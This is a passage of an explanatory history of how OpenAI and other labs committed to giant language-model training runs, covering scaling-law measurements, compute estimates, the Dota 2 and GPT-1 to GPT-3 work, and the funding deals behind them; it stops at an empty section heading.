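# How AI labs decided to start giant training runs before theory justified them

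## What a giant training run commits a lab to, and what a theory would have to show

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Between 2019 and 2022, a few companies trained language models far larger than any before them. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in May 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one that uses all its numbers on every piece of text). Google's PaLM reached 540 billion two years later. The companies trained these models even though no theory explained why a larger model should be better, and nobody could say in advance what the new models would be able to do. For each of these runs, and for the much costlier ones that followed up to 2026, the historical questions are what evidence the company had, how much it stood to lose, and who decided. The answers bear on whether anyone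 can predict a sudden gain in capability before a model exists, and on which safety conditions a developer should have to meet before training starts.

### Pretraining, loss and compute

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. Engineers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The text in OpenAI's early experiments on model size averaged about 1.4 tokens per word (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*). Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this step across hundreds of billions of tokens, without anyone labeling the text or supplying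 rules of grammar.

The loss is the average penalty for these predictions. The penalty for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. It expresses the loss as an effective number of choices, so a loss of 3 nats means the model is about as uncertain as someone picking among twenty equally likely tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, an old collection of newspaper prose. The previous best was 35.8. The same improvement looks much less impressive in nats, where the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02.

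OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposes that developers adopt perplexity as a common yardstick. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) tabulates the values he released, which include a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, for the later model GPT-3.5. GPT-3's perplexity is seven or eight times higher, but that gap doesn't measure how much the models improved, because OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 on internal source code, which is far more predictable than the newspaper prose used to test GPT-3. Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

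The size of a run is usually given in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and a rough estimate needs only two inputs. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes two operations plus four, or six per parameter per token. With N parameters and D tokens:

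C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 3.14 × 10^23 operations, the same figure Brown and colleagues give. They convert it to 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in 24 hours at 10^15 operations per second, so one such machine would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

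The formula leaves out the attention operation, by which the model relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues put that at usually less than a tenth of the total for the models they compared. The formula also counts only operations, while time and money depend on how close the chips run to their rated speed and on what the lab pays for them. For a design that uses only part of the model on each token, N must count only that part. With those reservations, the estimate has held up well, and the October 2026 review *Agentic Large Language Models* still uses it. The same budget C can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 disagreed widely about the best split.

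### What the lab commits, and when

Alongside GPT-3, OpenAI trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. By OpenAI's own figures, those seven took about 516 petaflop/s-days of compute in total, and the full-size model took about seven times that. A lab with a fixed number of chips can run many small experiments or one large one.

A model of this size does not fit on one processor, so engineers have to spread it across many, with fast links between them, and all the processors have to work on that one job until it ends. OpenAI used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. Someone must build or reserve such a cluster well before the run, when nobody knows the result. The run also takes up engineers. The paper by Brown and colleagues has 31 authors, and its list of contributions credits six with optimising OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models and another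 with writing fast low-level code for the chips. During this work, neither the machines nor the engineers are free for anything else. The displaced work is the hardest part of the commitment to see from outside, because experiments that never get chips are seldom written up.

The team settles the design last and finds it the hardest thing to revise. Before the run starts, the team chooses the number of layers, their width, the vocabulary, the mixture of texts and a schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. GPT-3's schedule lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion tokens, so the planned length of the run was part of the design. During the run, a team can pause, go back to a saved copy or change some settings, but changing the size of the model generally means starting again.

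GPT-3 shows a small consequence of that rigidity. The team had tried to remove passages from the training text that overlapped with its planned tests, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team found the problem only in a later analysis. Retraining on corrected data was too expensive, so the researchers kept the model, estimated how much the overlap had inflated its scores, and left several tests out of the paper. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, says that a lab can typically afford to train such a large model only once, so it has to estimate the best settings beforehand.

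A lab still has its cluster after a disappointing run, though. It loses the months, the electricity or rent, and whatever else it might have done. The exposure changes when a company signs for years of computing capacity against income it does not yet have. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* reports that Amodei, who led the research on GPT-3 and now runs the rival company Anthropic, expects extremely capable systems within a few years but finds it far from clear how quickly they will bring in revenue. Even if a lab in that position is right about the technology, it can lose heavily if the revenue comes later than it planned.

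### Three things "justified by theory" could mean

The claim that no theory justified these runs is true in some senses and false in others, and much of the disagreement about whether they were reckless or prudent comes from confusing these senses.

A theory might be just a fitted curve that a lab can extend. OpenAI had one by January 2020. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a smooth power law, a formula in which multiplying the input by a constant always multiplies the output by another constant. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, multiplied it by about 0.89. They fairly called this a "predictive framework", but using it to plan GPT-3 meant extending the line to a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the fit, and the data alone could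 not show where the line would stop. They knew it had to stop somewhere. Two of their own formulas contradicted each other at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, where the loss predicted from compute fell below what the slowly growing amount of training text should allow. They thought that figure might be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, counted slightly differently, which is within a factor of three of that figure.

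A theory might instead explain why the curve has its shape. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without referring to its molecules. Physicists eventually derived that law from the motion of molecules, and they can use the derivation to tell when the law fails. The scaling laws had no such derivation. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they lacked "a solid theoretical understanding" of any of the laws, which made it difficult to tell when to trust them. Three years later, Amodei still said that the reason scaling works was "almost entirely an empirical fact" (Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, an interview from 2023). In late 2024 he told Lex Fridman that "nothing but inductive inference" supported the expectation that progress would continue (Lex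 Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

The third sense is a rule that predicts a model's abilities from its loss. Labs want a low loss for the abilities it brings, such as translating or writing code, and a government may want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a better loss would mean better performance on real tasks. They warned that smooth improvement might hide abrupt changes, just as the steady growth of an economy does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. Amodei made the same distinction in 2023, when he told Patel that the loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that the point at which a model learns arithmetic or programming was very hard to predict. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to forecast than a particular day.

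Any such rule would now also have to cover training after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, published figures in December 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), which reports the comparison, attributes the gap to what happened after pretraining.

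A lab can have the curve without the explanation or the rule. This is not a fault in itself, since engineers have often built things on measured regularities that nobody could yet derive. Whether the curve was a sound basis for a given run depends on how far the lab extrapolated beyond its data and what it would have lost if the curve had bent. The following sections therefore examine, for each decision, the curve the lab had, any explanation for it, and what anyone could say beforehand about the model's abilities.

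### How far to trust the accounts

Papers are the best source for numbers, but a paper about a giant model usually appears after the run has succeeded. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains". They wrote that after seeing the gains, but the scaling paper from earlier the same year does contain the prediction. The GPT-3 paper doesn't give the price of the run or name whoever approved it.

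Emails released in lawsuits are useful because people wrote them without knowing how things would end. However, the parties choose which ones to publicise and how to present them. OpenAI published a timeline of its dispute with Elon Musk, its former co-chair, under a title asserting that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. In one entry, OpenAI says that by early 2017 research progress had led it to realise it would need billions of dollars for compute. That may well be accurate, but OpenAI published the timeline years later, while defending its own move towards a for-profit structure, and the claim supports that defence. Witnesses who testify under oath face hostile questioning and can be punished for lying. But they can still misremember, and lawyers ask about what is in dispute, which in a quarrel over a company's structure is mostly control and money.

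Journalists sometimes obtain material that no court has released. A 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, drew on memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked there. Outsiders cannot read those documents in full, and both men had left the company. When a source is unnamed, readers cannot judge that person's motive at all. Profiles also tend to concentrate credit on their subject. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people see Amodei as the visionary who pioneered GPT-3. Brown and colleagues state that he designed and led the research, but they credit Alec Radford with first demonstrating few-shot learning (doing a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt) and describe Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling.

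Interviews given years later are the richest source on motives, but they come mostly from people who turned out to be right. Those who bet on other ideas in 2018 are asked less often to explain their reasoning. Even careful speakers can get dates wrong. In Patel's 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that raw scale matters more than clever methods, in 2017. He adds that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, "had just come out" at the time, but OpenAI announced GPT-1 on June 11, 2018, according to a copy of the announcement at Longterm Wiki. He may have written the document in 2018, or he may have seen early results inside the company, which would fit his remark to Fridman that he first saw results from GPT-1 in 2017. He also says that Rich Sutton's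 March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" came "a couple years later", which slightly favours the earlier date, but the date remains uncertain without a dated copy of the document.

How confident Amodei was matters more than a year's difference in the dates. He told Fridman that he gained real conviction about scaling somewhere between 2014 and 2017. In 2026 he told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he was not sure, and that it was "a 50/50 thing". Both statements can be true if he was convinced of the direction of progress but unsure how far it would go. His admission of doubt probably deserves more weight, since it doesn't make him look prescient. Still, his interviews are consistent with OpenAI's researchers having had anything from even odds to firm belief before GPT-3, and only papers and messages from 2019 and early 2020 can narrow that range.

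## 2014–2018: the experiments that made scale look promising

Amodei traces his belief in scale to speech recognition. In November 2014 he joined the AI group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had given the researcher Andrew Ng a budget of $100 million, according to Big Technology. Amodei came from biology and knew little about the field. His job was to build the best speech recognizer he could, and the group had plenty of recordings and GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. He told Patel in 2023 that he began with the simplest experiments, which were to add layers to the network, train it for longer, and use new recordings and repeat them less. He saw "very consistent patterns" in the results. At first he assumed the patterns were peculiar to speech, and he didn't know that other researchers weren't thinking the same way.

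### The Baidu measurements

Amodei helped build Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system whose word error rate fell as a power law when the team added recordings and kept the model at 68 million parameters. Hestness, Narang and seven Baidu colleagues later tested whether the same thing happened outside speech. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition.

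For each task they took a design that had recently held the record, shuffled its training set and cut out portions of increasing size, each about twice as large as the one before. The portions spanned a factor of between a hundred and a thousand. For each portion they searched for the model size that made the fewest errors on data they had held back. They then fitted a formula:

error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. The table gives their exponents. The last two columns are calculated from them, assuming the power law continues.

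| Task | Measure of error | Exponent β | Doubling the data multiplies the error by | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 0.81 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | 0.81 | 10 times |
| Translation | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 0.92 | 225 times |
| Predicting characters | loss | −0.094 | 0.94 | 1,600 times |
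| Predicting words | loss | −0.066 | 0.96 | 36,000 times |

Theorists had expected power laws, but much steeper ones, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. An exponent of −0.5 means that halving the error takes four times as much data, as it does when someone estimates a coin's bias by counting heads. Hestness and colleagues proved a version of this in an appendix. They also tested the theory on translation, holding the model's size fixed as the theory assumes. Models of 17 and 48 million parameters gave exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, both shallower than −0.5. When they let the model grow with the data, as engineers do in practice, the exponent was only −0.128. They concluded that existing theory could not predict the exponents, so researchers would have to measure them.

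In the Baidu comparison, two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and elsewhere too a better design lowered the error without making it fall any faster. This was especially encouraging for anyone inclined to bet on size, because if it held generally, a better design would bring a one-time gain, while more data and compute would keep lowering the error. But the evidence that it held generally was thin, since both word-prediction designs were recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. Amodei told Patel that recurrent networks, because they cannot look far back in a text, would have a different slope from the transformer, the newer design that the GPT models use. Design probably mattered more than the Baidu comparison suggested.

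The word models began to depart from the fitted line once they had more than about a tenth of the available text. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor settings and closed much of the gap by adjusting the batch size and learning rate. They were probably right about the cause, but treating each departure from the line as a fault to fix makes the line harder to refute.

By these numbers, language was the least promising of the four fields. The researchers warned that language models would need far more data to improve significantly. Even unlimited text might not halve the loss, because nobody can predict every next word and some loss will always remain. But far more text is available than transcribed speech, because text needs no labeling. The gains also look larger in perplexity. Starting from a loss of 4 nats, doubling the data would lower perplexity by about 16%.

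### Dota 2 and the doubling of processors

OpenAI's own evidence came from Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five or, in a simpler version, one against one. OpenAI's bot practiced against itself using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for doing well). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, described the early work in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Brockman testified that Jakub Pachocki trained the first bot on 16 processor cores. The team then doubled the number of cores every week, "and the AI got 2x better". Brockman said the team expected the gains to taper off, but the gains never did.

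Brockman was recalling this nine years later, his account suited OpenAI's defense, and he didn't say how he measured "better". But messages from 2017 support the outline of his story. In June of that year, Sutskever told Musk in an email, which OpenAI later published, that a single Dota experiment was now using thousands of cores and that adding more improved performance. Doubling 16 cores six times gives 1,024, so even the weekly pace Brockman described is plausible.

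In August 2017, OpenAI's Dota 2 bot beat the professional player Danil Ishutin one-on-one. Its five-player successor, OpenAI Five, trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, about 8,000 times as many cores as the first bot. It played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. In 2018 it won two of three exhibition matches against a human team. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Szymon Sidor, who worked on the project, said that most of the work was engineering to scale up algorithms the team had already implemented.

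The project seems to have changed how important Sutskever thought computing power was relative to ideas. In February 2016 he had told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that massive clusters "play a less important role". By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. A month later he argued for this without relying on a fitted curve. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of longer experiments, he argued, and use a bigger model if an experiment is shorter, so their hardware limits what they can discover. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough machines.

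Dota was weaker evidence for language models than it may appear in hindsight. A bot that plays against itself can generate as much practice as its processors can handle, and its play is scored by the game. A language model learns from a finite supply of text and has no score to maximize except its accuracy at prediction. OpenAI's leaders also had not yet drawn the conclusion that later made them famous. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the company's "credible path" in software was self-play among competing agents, which he thought Dota and DeepMind's Go programs had validated. When Altman, another co-founder and later chief executive, sent Musk an update that December, he began with Dota and robot hands. He then turned to language, where he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year.

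### GPT-1 and the "Big Blob of Compute"

GPT-1, which OpenAI announced in June 2018, gave a reason to care about language in particular. Alec Radford trained a model to predict text, then showed that it could be adapted to many tasks by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Amodei told Patel that this was what really convinced him, and he described a good language model as "sort of halfway to everywhere". He had already thought that predicting the next word was surprisingly demanding. A model has to get the sum right to finish "two plus two equals", and it has to keep track of what Mary believes to continue a story in which Chuck removes an object while she is out of the room. GPT-1 suggested that what a model learned in this way would carry over to other tasks.

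The GPT-1 result concerned transfer from one task to another and did not show how performance would change with size. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the model had also learned from a narrow body of fiction, perhaps a billion words, and that improvement on such text did not carry over well to other kinds of writing. By his account, that changed only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. So in 2018 the evidence that scale worked came mostly from speech, images and games, and the evidence that a language model could be generally useful came from a single model.

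As Amodei recalled it for Patel, his internal document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" listed seven ingredients that matter. The first four were raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth was an objective that can keep improving as everything else grows, such as predicting text or winning a game. He described the last two only loosely, as normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network stable enough for it to learn. He says the document was not about language models in particular.

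The hypothesis was less crude than its name suggests, because compute is only one item on this list. But the length of the list also made the hypothesis hard to test. Many people regarded robotics as a counterexample. Amodei replied that robots had too little data, and that he saw the usual patterns within the data available. He may well have been right, but one could blame any disappointing result on a shortage of one of the other ingredients. As Amodei recalls it, the hypothesis also didn't predict how much improvement a given amount of compute would produce, so a lab could use it to choose a direction but not to decide how large a model to train.

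Amodei credits Sutskever with persuading him that the pattern was general. Shortly before OpenAI began, Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn", and that they will if they have good data, enough room and no obstacles. Despite this conviction, his email of early 2016 shows that clusters were not yet his first priority.

In 2019, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, stated the same idea in its most general form in "The Bitter Lesson". He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech and vision that general methods able to exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Amodei regards this as basically his own hypothesis. But Patel, who has interviewed Sutton, describes him as unconvinced by large language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the true core of human learning would not need such vast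 and specially prepared training.

### Why few researchers drew the same conclusion

Many people had seen gains like these. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 language experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, whose results also appear to follow a power law. They also cite a 2017 study of image recognition that found steady gains from more data but described them as logarithmic. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists three further studies with power laws in the size of the training data. The same paper notes that nobody had yet produced a formula to predict how error would change as the model itself grew. A lab needed that curve more than any other to justify a giant model, and OpenAI's researchers did not publish one for language until January 2020.

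Amodei told Patel that others held back partly for sociological reasons. A postdoctoral researcher needs an idea that looks clever and new, and "use more of everything" does not look like one. He said most people focused on the problem in front of them and did not look across fields. He also conceded that his own fixation on scale "may just have been random". Even the Baidu team, which had the most systematic evidence, mainly recommended using the curves to debug models, plan data collection and computing capacity, and design chips.

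There were also good scientific reasons for caution. The Baidu speech models had at most 193 million parameters, and GPT-3 would have about 900 times as many. The word models were trained on at most 40% of a billion-word collection, and GPT-3 would be trained on at least 500 times as much text. The Baidu researchers had already run out of GPU memory on their largest tests, and some of their training runs took as long as six weeks. They also expected every curve to flatten eventually, at an error that no amount of data could remove, and they could not tell how far off that point was.

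Some of the believers' other predictions were wrong. In the July 2017 email arguing for more hardware, Sutskever predicted that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network, by the end of August, and wrote that robotics should be completely solved within three years. Neither happened. Amodei has said that he was right about some things and wrong about most. An observer in 2018 could reasonably have given scale a fair chance of working while doubting its most confident advocates.

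A trend that has held over a factor of a hundred or a thousand is decent support for scaling up by another factor of ten, but poor support for another factor of a thousand. In July 2017, Sutskever asked for a less than tenfold increase, from 600 GPUs to 5,000. The machines would cost at most $12 million, and running them for a year would cost $5–6 million. If the gains had stopped there, OpenAI would have lost a sum its donors could cover and learned something important. But he also wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, perhaps to nearly $10 billion in total.

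### From compute to money

OpenAI could not pay for large-scale training as a charity. Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless, and promised to cover whatever others did not. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI (2024). Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 GPUs. Brockman later testified that OpenAI's compute cost about $30 million that year and was expected to cost $50 billion in 2026, as reported in Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026).

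The emails tie the change of structure closely to the Dota work. In June 2017 Musk answered Sutskever's update by asking for the least expensive way to keep compute from being a constraint. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by PC Gamer, he also phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask for more discounted computing for the project. In July Brockman proposed turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company for AI research and hardware from 2018. On August 11, the day the bot won, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt similarly told the jury in 2026 that the bot's success showed the founders how important compute was, and that dozens of meetings about a for-profit structure followed (Lawler, 2026).

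Those talks failed over control. Brockman testified that Musk rejected an equal split of the shares among himself, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. In September Musk proposed terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected that to change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman answered that the structure could leave him with absolute power over an extremely capable AI. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until it firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit.

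In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman wanted a major expansion, with custom chips and a massive data center, and reported that potential backers much preferred investing to donating. The founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency, but Musk refused to support it. Musk resigned as co-chair in February. That December Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk answered that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

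OpenAI blacked out parts of the emails it released, and in *The truth Elon left out* it accuses Musk of quoting Brockman's private journal selectively. The verdict did not settle who was right about the talks, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But the two sides agreed at the time on the need for compute, and Musk, who later sued over the for-profit, demanded the largest sums. The evidence on the need for compute is therefore more reliable than either side's account of who wanted control and why.

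In March 2019, before it had published any scaling laws for language models, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to scale much faster than planned and would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*. That October, with $1 billion from Microsoft already announced, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need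 more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*).

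## 2019–2020: how OpenAI decided to train GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it set up the company that could take investors' money. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-3 followed fifteen months later with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and 570 gigabytes of training data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Between the two models, Microsoft announced a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, six months before OpenAI published the formulas it had worked out for how much a larger model should improve.

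### What GPT-2 showed

GPT-2 was already very good at predicting text. Its perplexity on newspaper prose was 35.8, a score that GPT-3 later beat. GPT-2 could also attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that, given a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the list by roughly estimating how price depended on size. He said it did this badly, but had never been trained on that exact problem. The model could also translate a little between French and English, although OpenAI had filtered nearly all the French out of its training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes.

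On most such tasks, GPT-2 was far behind systems built for them. It correctly answered 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. On CoQA, which tests conversation about a passage, it scored 55, more than 35 points behind the best systems in 2020. Brown and colleagues reported these scores in the GPT-3 paper and concluded that learning from the prompt needed "substantial improvement" before it would be practical.

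OpenAI's researchers had a reason to hope that larger models would be better at learning a task from a prompt. To learn this way, a model must already hold many skills in its parameters. Larger models predicted text better, and models that predicted text better tended to score higher on other tasks. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, therefore called it "plausible" that learning from the prompt would also improve strongly with size. None of these steps was certain, and the paper presents GPT-3 as a test of the hypothesis. The gains turned out to be uneven across tasks.

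Other companies' larger models left it unclear whether increasing model size would keep improving results. By February 2020 Nvidia had trained a model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, doubling the size from 8 to 17 billion raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The GPT-3 paper quotes Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who took this as a sign that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 later raised the best score from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when the prompt included examples. Some of the gain from 76% to 86% came from the prompt, since a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 given examples also beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model.

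GPT-2 had been cheap to train. Brown and colleagues put its training compute at tens of petaflop/s-days, against several thousand for GPT-3. A later estimate of $5 million for GPT-3 implies a rate of about $1,400 per petaflop/s-day. At that rate, GPT-2 cost somewhere between $30,000 and a little over $100,000. A research group could spend that sum without much discussion, but spending a hundred times more required a sponsor.

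### Microsoft's fear of Google

The best record of why Microsoft became that sponsor is *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), an exchange between Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Microsoft later had to produce it in the US government's antitrust case against Google, and long passages are redacted. On June 12, 2019, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to produce the most impressive game-playing stunt, and that this had been a mistake. The Dota 2 result, which had persuaded OpenAI's founders that they needed far more computing power, had evidently not impressed him.

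Language models changed Scott's mind, because the labs were building them on infrastructure that Microsoft couldn't match. Microsoft had tried to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Although Google had published the design, Microsoft took about six months to train the model because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had held the model for at least six months before that, so Scott reckoned it had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. He could see the effects in Google's search results, where one measure of question answering had just jumped by ten percentage points, and in Gmail's sentence completion. He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, and that he had become "very, very worried".

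Nadella replied the same day and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He said Scott's email was very good and explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. Nadella evidently favored the deal already. In the legible parts of the email, Scott discussed a rival's lead in engineering and its effect on products that Microsoft also sold, without forecasting what a larger model would do or arguing that intelligence comes from scale.

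Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment on July 22, 2019. The two companies agreed to build supercomputers together, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud provider, which meant that much of its spending on computing would go back to Microsoft. In May 2020 Microsoft described the first of these supercomputers, which had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed computers in the world. Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper nine days after that announcement, on May 28, less than a year after Scott's email. Training GPT-3 on hardware that Microsoft supplied took nearly 600 times as much computation as training BERT-large, which had taken about 6 petaflop/s-days.

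### The scaling laws of January 2020

Meanwhile, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues at OpenAI were measuring how a language model's loss depends on its size, the amount of training text and the compute used to train it. Amodei guided the project. The team trained transformers on an enlarged version of GPT-2's text, about 23 billion tokens, and varied one factor at a time. They reported three main formulas, each for the case where only one of these factors is limited. The last column is calculated from these formulas.

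| Ingredient in short supply | Fitted loss (nats per token) | Range of the experiments | Effect on loss of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | falls by 16% |
| Text, D (tokens) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | falls by 20% |
| Compute, C (petaflop/s-days) | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | about eight powers of ten | falls by 11% |

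N excludes the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them. The compute formula applies when the team picks the best model size for each budget and trains in suitably small batches.

Several other results mattered to anyone planning a larger model. The network's shape had little effect on its loss. One model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with GPT-2's shape, so a team could choose the shape that suited its hardware. Recurrent networks predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, which fits Amodei's view that they have trouble looking far back. When the team tested its models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, the loss was slightly higher than on the training source, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew. Larger models were therefore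 better at predicting text in general, at least across the kinds the team tried.

The paper's most consequential advice was to spend extra compute mainly on a larger model. The reasoning rests on a fourth formula, which gives the loss of a model that is still in training and has plenty of fresh text:

loss ≈ (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of parameter updates, assuming very large batches. For a model of GPT-2's size, the first term is about 2.28, and the second is about 0.15 after 25,000 updates and 0.03 after 250,000. Training ten times longer therefore lowers the loss by about 0.12. Further training could remove at most the remaining 0.03, because only a larger model can reduce the first term. But with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model gets fewer updates. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best compromise is to stop when the loss is still about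 10% above the level where it would settle. Researchers usually trained until it was much closer. A model with 2.7 times as many parameters, stopped at 10% instead of 2%, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

Under this rule, the best model size grows with the compute budget C as C^0.73, and the amount of text as only C^0.27. Ten times the compute calls for a model about five times as large and about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this seems at odds with the separate formulas, in which adding text lowers the loss faster than adding parameters. But the text formula applies when a model is running out of text. A lab that could draw on the web was limited by compute instead, and a larger model learned more from each token. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues wrote. DeepMind showed in 2022 that they had favored model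 size too heavily over the amount of text.

The formula seems to have guided OpenAI's choice of model size, but OpenAI didn't follow it exactly. For GPT-3's budget, it gives an optimal size of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how one corrects for batch size. The team trained a model with 175 billion, on correspondingly more text. Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned hardware limits and the lower cost of running a smaller model afterwards as practical reasons to go below the optimum. Brown and colleagues don't explain their choice, but they credit Kaplan and McCandlish with using the laws to "help predict and guide" how far to scale model and data.

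### Where the laws had to fail

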